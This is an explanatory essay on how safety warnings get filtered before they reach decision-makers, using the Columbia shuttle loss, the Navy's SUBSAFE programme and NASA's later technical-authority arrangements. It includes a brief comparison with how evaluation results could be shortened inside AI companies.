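# Independent technical authority as a remedy for filtered safety information

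## How safety warnings are lost before they reach the decision

An independent technical authority is a body of engineers that is responsible for an organisation's safety requirements and can refuse to let work go ahead. It reports directly to top leadership and sits outside the line of managers who answer for schedule and cost. Its main purpose is to counter filtering, the loss or softening of a safety warning as it passes through people and summaries to whoever decides. The loss of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003 is an unusually well-documented case of filtering. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) published the e-mails, log entries and meeting transcripts in which the warning grew weaker, and recommended that NASA create an authority of this kind.

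### The foam strike on Columbia

Columbia lifted off on 16 January 2003 for a sixteen-day flight. About 82 seconds later, a large piece of insulating foam broke off the external fuel tank and hit the left wing. NASA's photo analysts noticed the strike on the launch film the next morning. No camera gave a clear view of the impact because one had lost track of the shuttle, another was out of focus, and a third showed only the top of the wing. The analysts had never seen such a large piece hit so late in the ascent. Bob Page, who chaired their group, asked Wayne Hale, a shuttle manager at Kennedy Space Center, about getting pictures of the wing in orbit, which meant asking the military.

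Two more requests for pictures followed on 21 January. By then engineers from NASA, Boeing and United Space Alliance (the contractor that ran most shuttle operations) had formed a Debris Assessment Team, and every member wanted pictures. Rodney Rocha, the team's NASA co-chair, e-mailed his engineering managers to ask whether they could "petition (beg) for outside agency assistance". Bob White, a United Space Alliance manager with staff on the team, telephoned Lambert Austin, who headed shuttle systems integration in Houston.

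All three requests failed the next morning. Hale and Austin had each called a Defense Department contact, and the military had started to work out how to take the pictures. Linda Ham, who chaired the Mission Management Team (the managers in charge of the flight), learned of this from Austin and tried to find out who had a "requirement" for images. She asked several managers and a flight director, and none of them claimed one. She did not ask the Debris Assessment Team. NASA withdrew its request to the military within 90 minutes of making it. The engineers took the refusal as a final answer to their own request, although it was partly a response to the photo group's earlier one. Rocha drafted an e-mail calling the decision "bordering on irresponsible" and showed it to a colleague, but never sent it. He later said he did not want to jump the chain of command.

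On 24 January the mission managers heard that the strike would require some tile repairs after landing. On 1 February Columbia re-entered the atmosphere with a hole in the leading edge of its left wing. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Executive Summary* describes how superheated air entered through the hole and melted the aluminium structure behind it until the wing failed. The orbiter broke up and all seven crew members died.

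A warning can come too late to help even if its content is intact. At the board's request, NASA later studied whether pictures of the damage could have saved Columbia's crew. By working around the clock, ground crews could have had a second shuttle, Atlantis, ready to launch by 10 February, and Columbia's carbon dioxide absorbers would have lasted until the 15th. The board considered a rescue conceivable if everything went smoothly and if managers had known for certain about the damage before the seventh day of the flight. That was 22 January, the day NASA cancelled the request for pictures. On that timetable, Page's request of 17 January mattered most, but it made no progress for five days.

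In July 2003, Ham told reporters that no formal request for satellite pictures had ever reached her (Spaceflight Now, *Ham overcome by emotion when describing anguish*, 2003). That is compatible with the board's account. The Debris Assessment Team had sent its request through the engineering directorate, outside the chain that ran the mission, and the managers who heard of it there took it for something an engineer wanted rather than an operational need. The board complained that she never put the question to the people analysing the strike.

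### Three causes of filtering

One cause is that each layer summarises for the next. The chain began with a Boeing engineer who ran Crater, an equation that estimates how deep debris will dig into the shuttle's heat-shield tiles. Its developers had checked it against projectiles of up to 3 cubic inches, but the foam was first estimated at 1,200 cubic inches. The calculated depth exceeded the thickness of the tile, which suggested a possible burn-through on re-entry. The team discounted this result because Crater had overstated the damage in tests with small projectiles and did not account for the denser layer at the bottom of each tile. For the wing's leading edge, which is made of a different material, the engineers extrapolated from old tests with ice and judged that it would hold.

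At 7 a.m. on 24 January the team presented five damage scenarios to Don McCormack, who managed the engineering support room for the mission. They stressed that they did not know where the foam had struck and that they were using Crater far outside its tested range, but reported that they had found no "safety-of-flight issue", NASA's phrase for a danger to the vehicle or crew. An hour later McCormack summarised this aloud for Ham's team, without the charts, mentioning "a lot of uncertainty" and giving the conclusion. Ham treated it as a question about replacing tiles, then called it "a turnaround issue only", meaning work to do between flights. The minutes of the meeting, which she signed, contain nothing about the debris.

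Nobody in this chain needed to lie. Each version was a recognisable shortening of the one before, but the uncertainty, which was the reason for wanting pictures, was lost along the way. The engineers did a good part of the softening themselves when they explained away Crater's result. A safety authority therefore has to see the analysis and its assumptions, because one that received only the engineers' conclusion would have passed on the same reassurance.

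The question that managers put to the engineers also filtered safety information. The board found that the engineers had to prove that the strike had made the shuttle unsafe, when the usual rule is to require proof that it is safe. A contractor manager told the team's other co-chair, Pam Madera, that NASA would seek pictures only for a "mandatory need", a term the engineers could not define. They could not justify the pictures without an estimate of the damage, which they needed the pictures to make.

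The burden of proof matters most when evidence is missing. A manager who must show that the wing is sound will respond to blurred film by ordering pictures, while one who waits for proof of damage will carry on. Ham had some reason not to seek pictures. Turning the shuttle to expose the wing would have interrupted science experiments, and notes obtained by the board record her as saying that nothing could be done even if pictures showed damage. But no one had checked how much the pictures would disrupt the mission or what the options were for a rescue. On 23 January, the day before the team reported, a flight director e-mailed the crew that there was "absolutely no concern for entry".

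Safety representatives, whose job was to object, attended meetings at every level, but the board describes them as passive. One safety contractor asked whether safety staff had taken part in the decision that the strike was harmless. When told that a colleague had taken part and agreed with the analysis, the contractor did not pursue the matter.

Money is part of the explanation. The board's chapter on organisational causes cites a 1990 review by the General Accounting Office, Congress's auditor, which found that the safety offices at NASA's field centres got most of their funds from the activities they were supposed to oversee. NASA had not changed this by 2003. Career incentives probably have a similar effect, though the evidence for this is thinner than for budgets. A safety engineer whose next post depends on the shuttle programme has a reason to avoid holding up a launch.

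Funding cannot be the only explanation, however. Formal independence from the shuttle programme did not give NASA's headquarters safety staff better analysis or the readiness to use it. Bryan O'Connor, NASA's most senior safety official, worked at headquarters, outside the programme, but when a colleague raised the pictures with him, he said he would defer to shuttle management. Three months earlier, the headquarters safety office had put the chance that foam would stay on the relevant part of the tank at 99 per cent. The board counted flights that this calculation had left out and concluded that foam had come off there on roughly one mission in ten.

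### Structural secrecy

News of the strike was shared openly, which does not fit a cover-up. On the day the photo analysts found the strike, they e-mailed a video clip of it to hundreds of people, and Hale telephoned both Ham and her superior, the shuttle programme manager Ron Dittemore. The concern about the strike was still lost before it reached the decision.

Diane Vaughan, a sociologist who wrote a book on the 1986 loss of the shuttle Challenger and later joined the accident board's staff, uses the term "structural secrecy" for the way an organisation's divisions and procedures keep people from seeing a danger, without anyone meaning to hide it. Work goes to separate groups, each with its own records and rules about what to send upward. People who follow those rules carefully can know less than the organisation as a whole.

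In October 2002, foam from the part of the tank that later shed foam onto Columbia hit a booster on another shuttle. The photo analysts recommended that managers class this as an "in-flight anomaly", as the managers had classed every earlier foam loss they knew of from that spot. The managers instead recorded it as an "action", and the deadline for a response slipped until after Columbia's flight. The board points out that the programme's rules required open anomalies, but not open actions, to be raised at Columbia's readiness review. The strike was therefore not raised, though nobody at the review broke a rule or concealed anything.

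Vaughan's *Changing NASA* explains how such choices could look reasonable at the time. Some part of the shuttle misbehaved on every flight, so a new anomaly did not by itself cause alarm. Sometimes a clean flight followed a bad one, which suggested that engineers had fixed the problem. Recurring damage came to look normal, and NASA had treated foam damage to the tiles as routine maintenance since the first shuttle flight in 1981. Vaughan calls this the normalisation of deviance. Her most useful observation for a designer of safety systems is that following procedure made matters worse, because managers and engineers who had obeyed every rule were convinced they had done everything possible for safety.

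Sherwood Boehlert, opening the hearing printed as the House Committee on Science's *The Columbia Accident Investigation Board Report* (2003), called the loss of Columbia preventable and wanted both the systemic and the individual failures rooted out. The board criticised managers by name for not asking and not listening, but warned that replacing them would not solve NASA's problems. Penalties for hiding information work only on people who know they are hiding it, so fixing structural secrecy requires changing who must see the evidence and who must agree to a decision.

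### The terms of the remedy

A programme is the part of an organisation that must deliver a product or mission on time and within budget. The shuttle programme, for instance, was working towards a space station launch on 19 February 2004, and NASA headquarters had given employees a screensaver that counted down to the date.

A requirement is a condition that the product must meet. Austin reminded Ham by e-mail on 22 January that the shuttle had had a basic "no debris" requirement from the beginning. A waiver is formal permission to go ahead although the product fails a requirement. If a valve must pass a test at 200 degrees and has passed only at 180, a waiver lets it fly and records the reasons. Technical authority is the right to set requirements and to grant or refuse waivers, and it belongs to someone other than the programme manager. Otherwise, a manager who is behind schedule would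 decide whether a requirement applies.

A concurrence is the technical authority's required signature agreeing to a decision that someone else makes. In 2002 a task force on the shuttle's future proposed a similar arrangement, in which certifying a launch would require three "keys" held by NASA, the operating contractor and an independent safety office. The board thought the scheme imperfect but wanted an independent body with the power to stop launch preparations or step in during a flight.

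A veto is the power to block a decision unless a named superior overrules the block. A safety officer with a veto could have blocked the cancellation of the pictures on 22 January, leaving Ham to persuade, say, the head of NASA to overrule him. But the safety staff were mostly silent in the Columbia case, and a safety officer's silence holds up a decision only if it needs his concurrence. If he has only a veto, the decision goes through unless he objects.

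### The same chain in an AI company

A company that builds advanced AI could fail in the same way. Evaluators, who test what a model can do and how it behaves, report to research managers, who pass a shorter account to product managers, who pass a still shorter one to the few people who approve further training, internal use or public release. The evaluator knows which tests ran out of time and how much the result might change if someone tried harder to draw a dangerous ability out of the model. A one-line verdict leaves that out, much as "no safety-of-flight issue" left out the size of the foam. The burden of proof can also reverse, because a test that finds nothing is easy to read as evidence of safety when it may only show the limits of the test. Evaluators who sit inside the research or product organisation also depend on it for their budget, computing time and next job. All of this can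 happen without a bad executive when there is a launch date, several layers of management and a result that takes more than one slide to explain.

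## Deciding what the safety authority controls

Anyone who sets up a technical authority has to choose which decisions to take away from the programme. The authority needs enough of them that managers can't overrule it like any other adviser, but not so many that it ends up running the project and worrying about the schedule as managers do.

Before the loss of Columbia, the shuttle programme made all of these decisions itself, including whether to waive its own safety requirements. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded that this was not an effective check. "The programme should not be deciding its own margins," board member Stephen Turcotte said, as quoted in Graham Warwick's report on the findings for *Flight International*.

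The Columbia Accident Investigation Board recommended that a new body of engineers control the technical requirements (R7.5-1). It also recommended putting the staff who check safety under NASA headquarters and taking them off the programme's payroll (R7.5-2). The board wanted a detailed plan for both changes before the shuttle flew again, and yearly progress reports to Congress. It let NASA decide how to organise the two groups, and NASA has since tried two arrangements.

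### What R7.5-1 takes from the programme

R7.5-1 lists eight duties as a minimum. One is to write and maintain the technical standards for every part of the shuttle, because whoever controls a standard can satisfy it by redefining it. At Kennedy Space Center, for example, NASA's quality staff and United Space Alliance had departed from the industry's definition of "foreign object debris" (stray material that could damage a vehicle) and used terms such as "processing debris". The board told them to return to the industry's definition and drop any "statistically deceptive" alternatives.

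Only the authority would be able to grant waivers, too. The shuttle had 4,222 critical items whose failure would destroy the orbiter and kill the crew, and the board found that NASA had granted waivers for 3,233 of them, about three in four. NASA issued a waiver whenever it could not redesign or replace a part, and it had left more than a third of the waivers unreviewed for ten years. Some were surely unavoidable, since a spacecraft will always have parts without a backup. But a 1988 review had found no consistent criteria for granting waivers, and a bias in the paperwork towards showing that the design was safe. If every request goes to one office, its engineers can at least apply the same criteria each time and keep track of how many waivers have been granted.

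Three of the duties concern hazard analysis. The authority would own the hazard reports and the studies of how each part could fail, look for trends, and search for dangers that cross from one part of the vehicle to another. Since 2001 the programme had required Boeing to study each subsystem separately, but not to analyse hazards across the whole vehicle. Foam is easy to miss in separate studies because it came off the tank, which one project office managed, and hit the orbiter, which another managed. After foam damaged an orbiter in June 1992, the integration office closed its file by calling the damage an "accepted flight risk", while the tank office closed its own by saying that the foam was not a safety issue. The board pointed out this inconsistency, which recurred ten years later. Trends were also hard to see, because the main problem database included only the foam strikes that managers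 had declared anomalies. NASA did not notice two of the earlier foam losses from the spot that later shed the foam that damaged Columbia until the board made it review its launch pictures.

Deciding what counts as an anomaly may be the most powerful duty on the list. According to the board's history of the foam losses, NASA's rules required a named part of the agency to fix an "in-flight anomaly", or prove it harmless, before the next launch. Whoever classified a problem therefore decided whether that requirement applied. An authority that classifies anomalies also needs control of the rule that an open anomaly stops a launch, because moving classification out of the programme is not enough if the rule isn't enforced. In 1992 NASA launched a shuttle with a foam anomaly still open for the first time, and after heavy foam loss in 1997 it kept an anomaly open through nine more missions.

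Another duty is to verify launch readiness independently. NASA's safety organisations already held their own review before each flight, but the division chief who ran it for headquarters also advised the programme on safety, so he was assessing his own work. The board's example of a better check was the one done for the Air Force by the Aerospace Corporation, a federally funded research centre with its own laboratories and analysts. The corporation sends the Air Force a formal letter when it has verified that a rocket is ready. The board credits this process with reducing engineering errors and gives a failure rate of 2.9 per cent, against 14.6 per cent for commercial launches. The two groups of launches may have differed in other ways, such as the rockets used, so the check probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

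The authority's eighth duty was to approve the terms for recertifying the shuttle, which the board required if NASA wanted to fly it beyond 2010. Headquarters would fund the authority directly, and the authority would have no responsibility for schedule or programme cost.

### Who commands and pays the safety staff

R7.5-2 covers the safety and quality staff who check whether the programme has met the requirements. It gives NASA's headquarters safety office direct command of everyone doing this work for the shuttle, and a budget independent of the programme. In 2003 that office set policy and gave advice. The shuttle programme manager had a safety staff of one and bought other safety services from NASA's field centres, so the amount of checking depended on what the programme could spend.

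The money also affected what safety staff could contribute to meetings. The board said these staff had to either rubber-stamp the programme's analysis or argue against people who almost always had more information. A separate budget helps with this only if some of it pays for analysts.

NASA had received similar advice in 1986, when the presidential commission on the loss of Challenger asked for a safety office with direct authority, enough staff and independence from the programmes. NASA created the office that July under an associate administrator, but gave him no direct authority over safety work across the agency and left much of that work dependent on money from the programmes and field centres. An organisation can nominally follow a recommendation like R7.5-2 by appointing a senior person, so anyone judging the result should ask which staff that person can direct and who pays them.

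### SUBSAFE

The board took much of its model from the US Navy, especially from SUBSAFE, the programme that keeps submarines watertight. On 10 April 1963, USS Thresher sank during a deep test dive with 129 people aboard. Sullivan (2003), in *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan*, told Congress that the Navy does not know the exact cause but believes a pipe joint failed and flooded the engine room. Spray then short-circuited the electrical equipment, the reactor shut down, and ice blocked the air system that should have emptied the ballast tanks.

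Thresher had about 3,000 such joints. At her last overhaul the shipyard used a new ultrasonic test on 145 of them, on condition that the testing did not delay the ship. Fourteen per cent of those were substandard, which suggests more than 400 bad joints in the whole submarine. The shipyard limited the inspection to fit the schedule, even though the results gave a strong reason to extend it.

The Navy created SUBSAFE less than two months after the sinking. It covers only what is needed to keep water out of the submarine and to make sure the crew can bring it back to the surface if water gets in. Other programmes deal with fire, weapons and the reactor, and SUBSAFE does not cover whether the submarine can carry out its mission. This narrow scope probably makes it easier to hold firm on the requirements, because there are fewer of them and the reason for each is clear.

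Three offices in the Naval Sea Systems Command share the work. The programme manager runs the construction or overhaul, answers for cost and schedule, and must make sure the submarine meets the requirements. The technical authority sets those requirements and approves any departure from them. It acts through named engineers, who each hold a formal warrant for one technical field and are accountable for their decisions in it. The quality assurance office manages SUBSAFE and audits everyone who does SUBSAFE work. According to the board, a programme manager cannot change a requirement unless both other offices approve.

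All three meet at certification. The programme manager presents the documents to a senior official with the other two offices present, and both must agree. Any of the three can stop the process until the problem is resolved, and the official has to confirm that they have discussed any dissent. A submarine that passes can go to sea for trials, and a further review follows before the Navy allows unrestricted operation.

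Certification depends on signed records that the Navy calls objective quality evidence, such as weld forms, test results, assembly records and waivers. The worker who signs certifies that the job met the requirements. The Navy keeps these records for the life of the submarine. Without them, Sullivan testified, it cannot certify the work, "no matter who did the work or how well it was done". Later repairs to any part that SUBSAFE covers need a new set of signed records.

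The Navy checks all this with two kinds of audit. In a certification audit, auditors compare a planned sample of one submarine's records and installed equipment with the requirements. In a functional audit, they check whether an organisation, such as a shipyard, a contractor or the Navy's own headquarters, has procedures that can produce work that meets the requirements. Auditors also watch jobs in progress, and the shipyards and the fleet have to audit themselves.

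The offices are only partly separate. The quality assurance office and the technical representative at the certification meeting both belong to the Undersea Warfare Directorate, whose head certifies submarines after an overhaul. But a different directorate, the one Sullivan led, has final authority over SUBSAFE's technical requirements.

Between 1915 and 1963 the Navy lost sixteen submarines outside combat, about one every three years. From then until Sullivan testified in October 2003 it lost one, USS Scorpion, in 1968. At the old rate it would have lost about thirteen. Scorpion was not SUBSAFE certified, and Sullivan said the evidence pointed to a cause the programme would not have prevented.

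SUBSAFE should not get credit for the whole improvement, because the earlier period includes decades of much older submarines, and design, training and rescue from flooding all changed after 1963. Sullivan was also partly responsible for the programme he was describing. The Navy did not make the quality assurance office independent until 1985, so the three-way split that the board admired cannot explain the first two decades of the record. Audits and reviews around that time found that staff were becoming complacent and starting to treat standards as goals. By 2003 Sullivan was worried that staff cuts would leave too few engineers to oversee the work.

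### A waiver that the programme grants itself

The shuttle's specification said that no debris should come off the critical zone of the external tank on the launch pad or during ascent, apart from normal erosion by heat. The orbiter's heat shield had to withstand only very slight impacts. The first flight, in 1981, did so much damage that NASA had to replace more than 300 tiles, and most later flights shed foam too.

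NASA handled these failures by closing anomalies instead of writing a waiver for each flight, but the effect was the same because the shuttle flew without meeting the requirement. In 1983 a 19-by-12-inch piece came off the bipod ramp, a foam wedge where the orbiter's nose attaches to the tank. NASA repaired the orbiter and closed the anomaly, but the flight-readiness documents contained nothing about correcting the cause. After another loss in 1990, engineers made small vent holes in the foam, on the theory that trapped gas was breaking it off. By 1992 NASA was treating the damage as an accepted risk, and in 2003 it was still studying the trapped-gas theory.

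The board treats the decision to keep flying after the October 2002 foam loss as pivotal. Ron Dittemore, the programme manager, chaired the meeting that recorded the loss as an action rather than an anomaly. The meeting gave the tank project until 5 December to find the cause, although the next shuttle was due to launch on 10 November.

On 31 October the tank project's manager, Jerry Smelser, presented the case for flying. He argued in his slides that foam had not caused dangerous damage in 112 flights, that the ramp's design had not changed, that the people who applied the foam each had over 20 years' experience, and that another loss of foam was no more likely than before. The claim about the design was false. SUBSAFE would not have accepted the workers' experience as evidence, because it requires records of the work. On likelihood, the board observed that he could equally have said that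 foam was just as likely to come off again.

The head of NASA's headquarters safety office questioned the reasoning, and those at the meeting changed the verdict from "not a safety-of-flight issue" to "accepted risk". NASA defined an accepted risk as a threat that it understood, could not completely eliminate and considered unlikely to recur. Nobody had established why the foam came off, and Smelser's own slides listed three earlier flights with the same problem. Managers signed the flight certificate anyway. If the launch had slipped past early December, the space station's crew would have exceeded their 180-day limit in orbit and the programme would have missed a major construction date. The people who accepted the risk were also responsible for those dates. That launch, the last before Columbia's, took place at night, so no pictures show whether the shuttle lost foam.

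### The same waiver from an independent authority

Under R7.5-1, with the SUBSAFE rules on evidence, the decision could have gone like this:

1. The authority declares the October foam loss an anomaly. The next shuttle cannot launch until NASA has fixed the problem or the authority has granted a waiver.
2. The programme manager applies for a waiver for one flight. He states which requirement the tank fails, why the flight cannot wait for a repair, and what evidence shows that the orbiter would survive a strike.
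3. The authority's engineers check the application. They compare the claim about the ramp with the drawings and find the design change. They count the known losses against the flights with usable pictures, and get a rate several times the 1 per cent that the headquarters safety office had calculated. Nobody can tell them what a large piece would do to the wing's leading edge, so they order a test.
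4. The authority refuses the waiver or grants it with conditions, such as a daylight launch, pictures of the wing in orbit and a plan for a damaged orbiter.
5. The programme manager accepts the conditions, delays the flight, or appeals to the head of NASA. He cannot go ahead on his own signature.
6. Before launch, the authority verifies that the programme has met the conditions. The waiver ends when the shuttle lands, so Columbia needs a new one.

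If the authority had set the same conditions for Columbia, the engineers would not have had to justify a "mandatory need" for pictures. This is a reconstruction, and the board was more cautious. It said that if managers had taken the October loss more seriously, they might have responded differently to the strike on Columbia, or Columbia might not have flown at all.

An independent authority can also grant a bad waiver. The headquarters safety staff had no launch to deliver, and they still produced their 99 per cent figure. But the procedure gives the decision to someone who gains nothing from the launch date and must leave written reasons for others to check.

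### Who is responsible when two parties decide

The obvious objection to dividing a decision is that it blurs responsibility. A programme manager may check less carefully because the authority will check too, and the authority may do the same because it assumes the manager knows his own vehicle. After an accident, each can blame the other for having approved the decision.

NASA's experience partly supports this. One division chief at Johnson Space Center represented the centre, the shuttle programme and headquarters on safety, and the board wrote that this arrangement confused accountability "in a manner that almost defies explanation". NASA's inspector general had found in 2001 that this chief and another official had nearly identical job descriptions but reported to different managers. The board also took seriously the theory that extra layers of protection make an organisation more complex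 and can themselves cause failures.

The usual reply is that one party can be responsible for the requirement while another is responsible for the mission. At Johnson, several people had the same safety job, whereas a programme manager and a technical authority have different ones. The manager decides how to build and fly the vehicle, and answers for meeting the requirement, the schedule and the budget. The authority decides what the requirement is and whether a flight can go ahead without meeting it. The programme manager is responsible if a part fails because the shipyard ignored the standard, and the technical authority is responsible if it fails because the standard was too weak or because of a waiver. NASA's Diaz Team, which examined how the board's findings applied across the agency, drew a similar distinction in *Organizational Structure*, taking "checks" to mean a second party reviewing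 a decision and "balances" to mean spreading authority among parts of the organisation. It said that NASA had to define everyone's roles clearly.

This reply is convincing for standards and waivers, where each decision has one owner, but less so for launch readiness, where the programme and the authority both judge whether the same vehicle is fit to fly. SUBSAFE reduces the overlap by having the programme manager vouch for the submarine's condition, the technical authority for the requirements and exceptions, and the quality assurance office for the audits. Anyone copying the arrangement should write down what each signature means, because the original objection would apply again if they all meant "safe to proceed".

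## Where to place the authority: NASA's two arrangements since Columbia

The accident board let NASA decide where to place the authority's engineers. In late 2004, NASA gave the authority to individual experts who answered to the chief engineer at headquarters. In 2006, it moved the authority into the ordinary management of its field centres, where most of its engineers work, and has kept it there. The choice affects how many people a warning has to pass through on its way up, and who pays and promotes them.

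### Warrant holders under the chief engineer

NASA took fifteen months to settle the first arrangement, issuing the policy on 23 November 2004. The Return to Flight Task Group, a panel NASA appointed to assess its response to the accident board, found that the field centres and some safety staff had resisted the plan. The centres argued that they could manage technical authority better than headquarters could. The safety staff objected because the plan transferred certain standards, and the right to waive them, from their own offices to the engineers.

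Under this policy the Administrator, who heads NASA, delegated authority over technical requirements to the chief engineer, who passed it on through warrants. Like the Navy's, these warrants went to named people and covered a defined field. Promotion into a job did not bring a warrant. System warrant holders each covered one large piece of equipment. The shuttle had three, for the orbiter, propulsion and ground operations, and the space station had one. Discipline warrant holders each covered a technical field across the agency. In March 2005 the chief engineer added a warrant for system safety engineering, which includes the analysis of hazards and failures.

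A warrant holder set the standards in his field and approved or refused every departure from them. He also had to ensure that engineers analysed hazards and used the results, and to state his position at reviews such as the one before each flight. No warrant holder could watch an entire orbiter alone, so warrant holders recruited "trusted agents", engineers around the agency who gathered and analysed data for them. Headquarters paid for the work of both groups from a fund that the programmes did not control.

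In 2005, an engineer at Johnson Space Center who doubted an analysis of tile damage could tell a trusted agent or go directly to the warrant holder for the orbiter, who could consult a discipline warrant holder about the material. If the tiles did not meet the requirement, the orbiter warrant holder could refuse to approve an exception. If the programme manager disputed the refusal, the question went to headquarters, where the chief engineer reported to the Administrator. On paper, none of this required the agreement of Johnson's director. The warrant system would have given Rodney Rocha, who was unwilling to jump the chain of command during Columbia's flight, another way to raise his concerns.

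The system also had weak points. A warrant holder ranked equal to a programme manager only on questions of human safety. Trusted agents charged the headquarters pool only for the hours they spent working for a warrant holder, so some may have spent the rest of the week working for the programme they were helping to check.

NASA only partly adopted the board's recommendation on safety staff. It kept safety offices under the centre directors because it wanted those directors to retain some responsibility for safety, but it gave the headquarters safety chief authority to select, remove and appraise each centre's safety director. The share of shuttle safety spending that needed the programme's approval fell from about 99 per cent to about 70 per cent, and most of that 70 per cent paid for the contractors' own safety staff. The shuttle's safety manager still reported to the programme manager and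 was the voting safety member of the Mission Management Team.

The task group judged the warrant system fully consistent with the board's intent, but was less sure that it would last. Roles were still unclear, some warrants would remain unfilled when the shuttle flew again, and reorganising so much so close to the planned launch had caused confusion. The group wrote that the system's survival would be one measure of NASA's willingness to change.

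### How the shuttle programme got around its requirements

Seven members of the task group added a much harsher assessment in an annex to the *NASA Return to Flight Task Group Final Report* (Crippen, Daniel and colleagues, 2005). They wrote it before Discovery made the first flight after Columbia in July 2005. Their main subject was leadership, but several of their examples concern requirements and waivers, which the new authority was supposed to control.

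The programme had drawn so much criticism for its many waivers that it was reluctant to add more. In February 2005 the external tank project said it would list the gaps in the tank's certification in a "Verification Limitations Document", and that this would make waivers unnecessary. Crippen and colleagues credited the project with writing the gaps down, but pointed out that the document obscured how many requirements the tank failed to meet.

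An authority that controls only waivers loses its power when a programme stops applying for them, which it can do by giving departures from requirements another name. At Discovery's flight readiness review, the shuttle programme's documents contained eleven definitions of "waiver", seven of "deviation" and five of "exception". The rules for a technical authority should therefore cover every departure from a requirement, whatever the programme calls it.

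The rule against dangerous debris went through several of these forms. After 113 flights, the programme accepted that the tank would go on shedding pieces of a potentially critical size. It first added a limit of 1,500 foot-pounds on the energy of a piece hitting the orbiter, a figure taken from unvalidated computer models. Tests then showed that the panels on the wing's leading edge could not reliably survive such an impact, but the project had already modified tanks to meet the limit. Someone proposed a permanent waiver for the tank. When this caused controversy, an alternative proposal would have written an "exception" into the original rule so that no waiver was needed.

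The programme was also flexible about its own tests. In March 2005, the task group asked whether the tank would change once the model results were in. The reply was "that's why we're changing the models so we don't have to change the tank". For a review the next month, the programme compared the impact the orbiter could withstand with the impact it was likely to receive. If the ratio was below 1.5, serious damage counted as "infrequent", and a higher ratio made it "remote", the more reassuring category. One area of the tank had a ratio of 1.1, but some of those present argued that it should count as remote anyway. Managers then announced, during the review, that 1.5 was a guideline and not a rule.

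Ice forming on the tank was another danger because it could break off during launch. According to Crippen and colleagues, managers recognised it as potentially critical debris only after Michael Griffin, the new Administrator, intervened personally at a technical review. On his orders, NASA postponed the launch to July and fitted a heater. Crippen and colleagues thought that without him, Discovery might well have flown with a known danger that nobody had acknowledged.

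The warrant system was only a few months old and incomplete, so all this is weak evidence against its design. It is better evidence that a policy document alone does not restrain a programme. In the case of the ice, the Administrator had to do the new authority's job. The seven members also observed that NASA had encouraged everyone to speak up, so more people were talking but not many more were listening.

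### Simulating how an authority succeeds or decays

In *Risk Analysis of NASA Independent Technical Authority* (2005), Nancy Leveson, Nicolas Dulac and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology examined whether the warrant system could last. They analysed NASA's organisation much as an engineer would analyse a control system, in which an accident happens because some part fails to keep the process within safe limits. They listed what the authority had to achieve, matched each task to the person or office responsible, and looked for ways each could fail. For example, a warrant holder might approve an unsafe exception or reach the right decision too late. They identified about 250 risks and separated those that needed immediate attention from those that mattered later or that ordinary management could handle.

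They then built a system dynamics model, a set of equations for quantities that affect one another over time. The model linked the technical authority's influence to factors such as launch pressure, the skill of safety staff, and how well NASA learned from incidents. The team ran it 200 times, randomly varying the assumptions about the authority by up to 30 per cent in either direction.

In about three-quarters of the simulation runs, the authority became effective and kept risk low for a long time. In the rest, it gained influence quickly and then lost it, after which risk rose and accidents followed. Similar starting points could lead to such different results because changes in the authority's reputation reinforced themselves. A good reputation attracts capable engineers, whose decisions improve it further. If the reputation falls, good people avoid the authority and its decisions get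 worse. In the failing runs, unresolved problems piled up and the programme relied on more waivers to keep flying.

A good first year proves little, since the authority also did well at first in the runs that ended badly. The study also compared two possible warning signs. The number of outstanding waivers tracked risk but rose noticeably only after risk had begun to climb fast, while the number of problems under investigation responded sooner. Someone judging an authority should probably follow both figures and ask whether its posts still attract people whom other engineers respect.

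The three-quarters figure describes what happened in a model that turns things like credibility into numbers, within a range of assumptions that the researchers chose, so it is not an estimate of NASA's chance of success. The feedback loop is the more useful result, and it does not depend on the exact proportion. NASA never found out which path its own system would have taken, because it began to dismantle the system the following year.

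### The move to the field centres

Griffin and the chief engineer changed the arrangement after Discovery's flight. In an e-mail to NASA executives in April 2006, Griffin explained that programme managers had to comply with the technical requirements for safe operation but could not change them. Designated engineers would set those requirements under a separate line of authority that ran through the directors of the field centres to him. Before a flight, the technical authority would certify that the requirements were good enough for a safe flight, the programme manager would certify that the programme had met them, and the safety staff would certify that the manager had complied. Because each party certifies something different, the arrangement addresses much of the concern that shared decisions blur responsibility.

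NASA phased out the warrants and gave the authority to each centre's engineering managers, within their normal chain of command, and to a chief engineer for each project. Responsibility for a requirement passed from one expert to the organisation that worked in the relevant discipline. NASA also planned a corps of Technical Fellows, senior specialists who would lead their disciplines across the agency and look after its standards but would not exercise technical authority. Discipline warrant holders had held both agency-wide expertise and the right to refuse an exception, which the new arrangement gave to different people.

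NASA said it made the change to remove any doubt about who was responsible for technical work, since the warrant system had placed a second set of experts alongside the managers who already ran engineering at the centres. It also thought its technical expertise had become too thin, and that it needed to strengthen engineering generally instead of relying on a few warrant holders.

Griffin also thought some staff were claiming too much authority. In a second e-mail, in May 2006, he complained that people outside the programmes believed they owned all requirements, including those for what a mission should accomplish. He wrote that engineers at the centres could argue their case on mission performance, but programme managers and their superiors would decide unless his office overruled them. This boundary is sensible because it keeps the technical authority from running the project.

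None of these reasons answers the argument for keeping the authority at headquarters. A centre director does not report to a programme manager, so the new reporting line is formally independent. But the director has to keep a large workforce employed, and programmes supply much of the work. A director who supports a refusal may delay the project that pays for many of the centre's jobs.

The centres also argued, with good reason, that a warrant holder had to borrow staff to check a programme's analysis, whereas a director of engineering has permanent staff and can order the work done. The second arrangement probably gives the authority more engineering capacity, but also a longer route to the top, through a director with divided interests.

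### The three branches today

NASA's *Office of Chief Engineer Functions* describes the present arrangement. Technical authority begins with the Administrator, who delegates it to the associate administrator. It then divides into three branches, with engineering under the chief engineer, safety under the chief of safety and mission assurance, and the health of crews and others under the chief health and medical officer. All three pass through the centre directors, who delegate authority to selected individuals at their centres.

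Each branch approves changes to and waivers of the requirements it is responsible for. Holders of the authority must also give an independent view of a project's work. The programme manager is still responsible for the mission's safety and success, so he cannot defend a bad decision by saying that the technical authority approved it.

An engineer at Johnson who doubts an analysis today would normally start with her project's chief engineer, who advises the project but gets his authority from the centre. If he cannot settle the matter, it goes to the centre's director of engineering and then to the centre director. From there it can go to NASA's chief engineer, the associate administrator and finally the Administrator. Details differ between centres. A safety concern goes through the centre's safety director and the same centre director to the safety chief at headquarters, and a medical concern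 follows a similar path.

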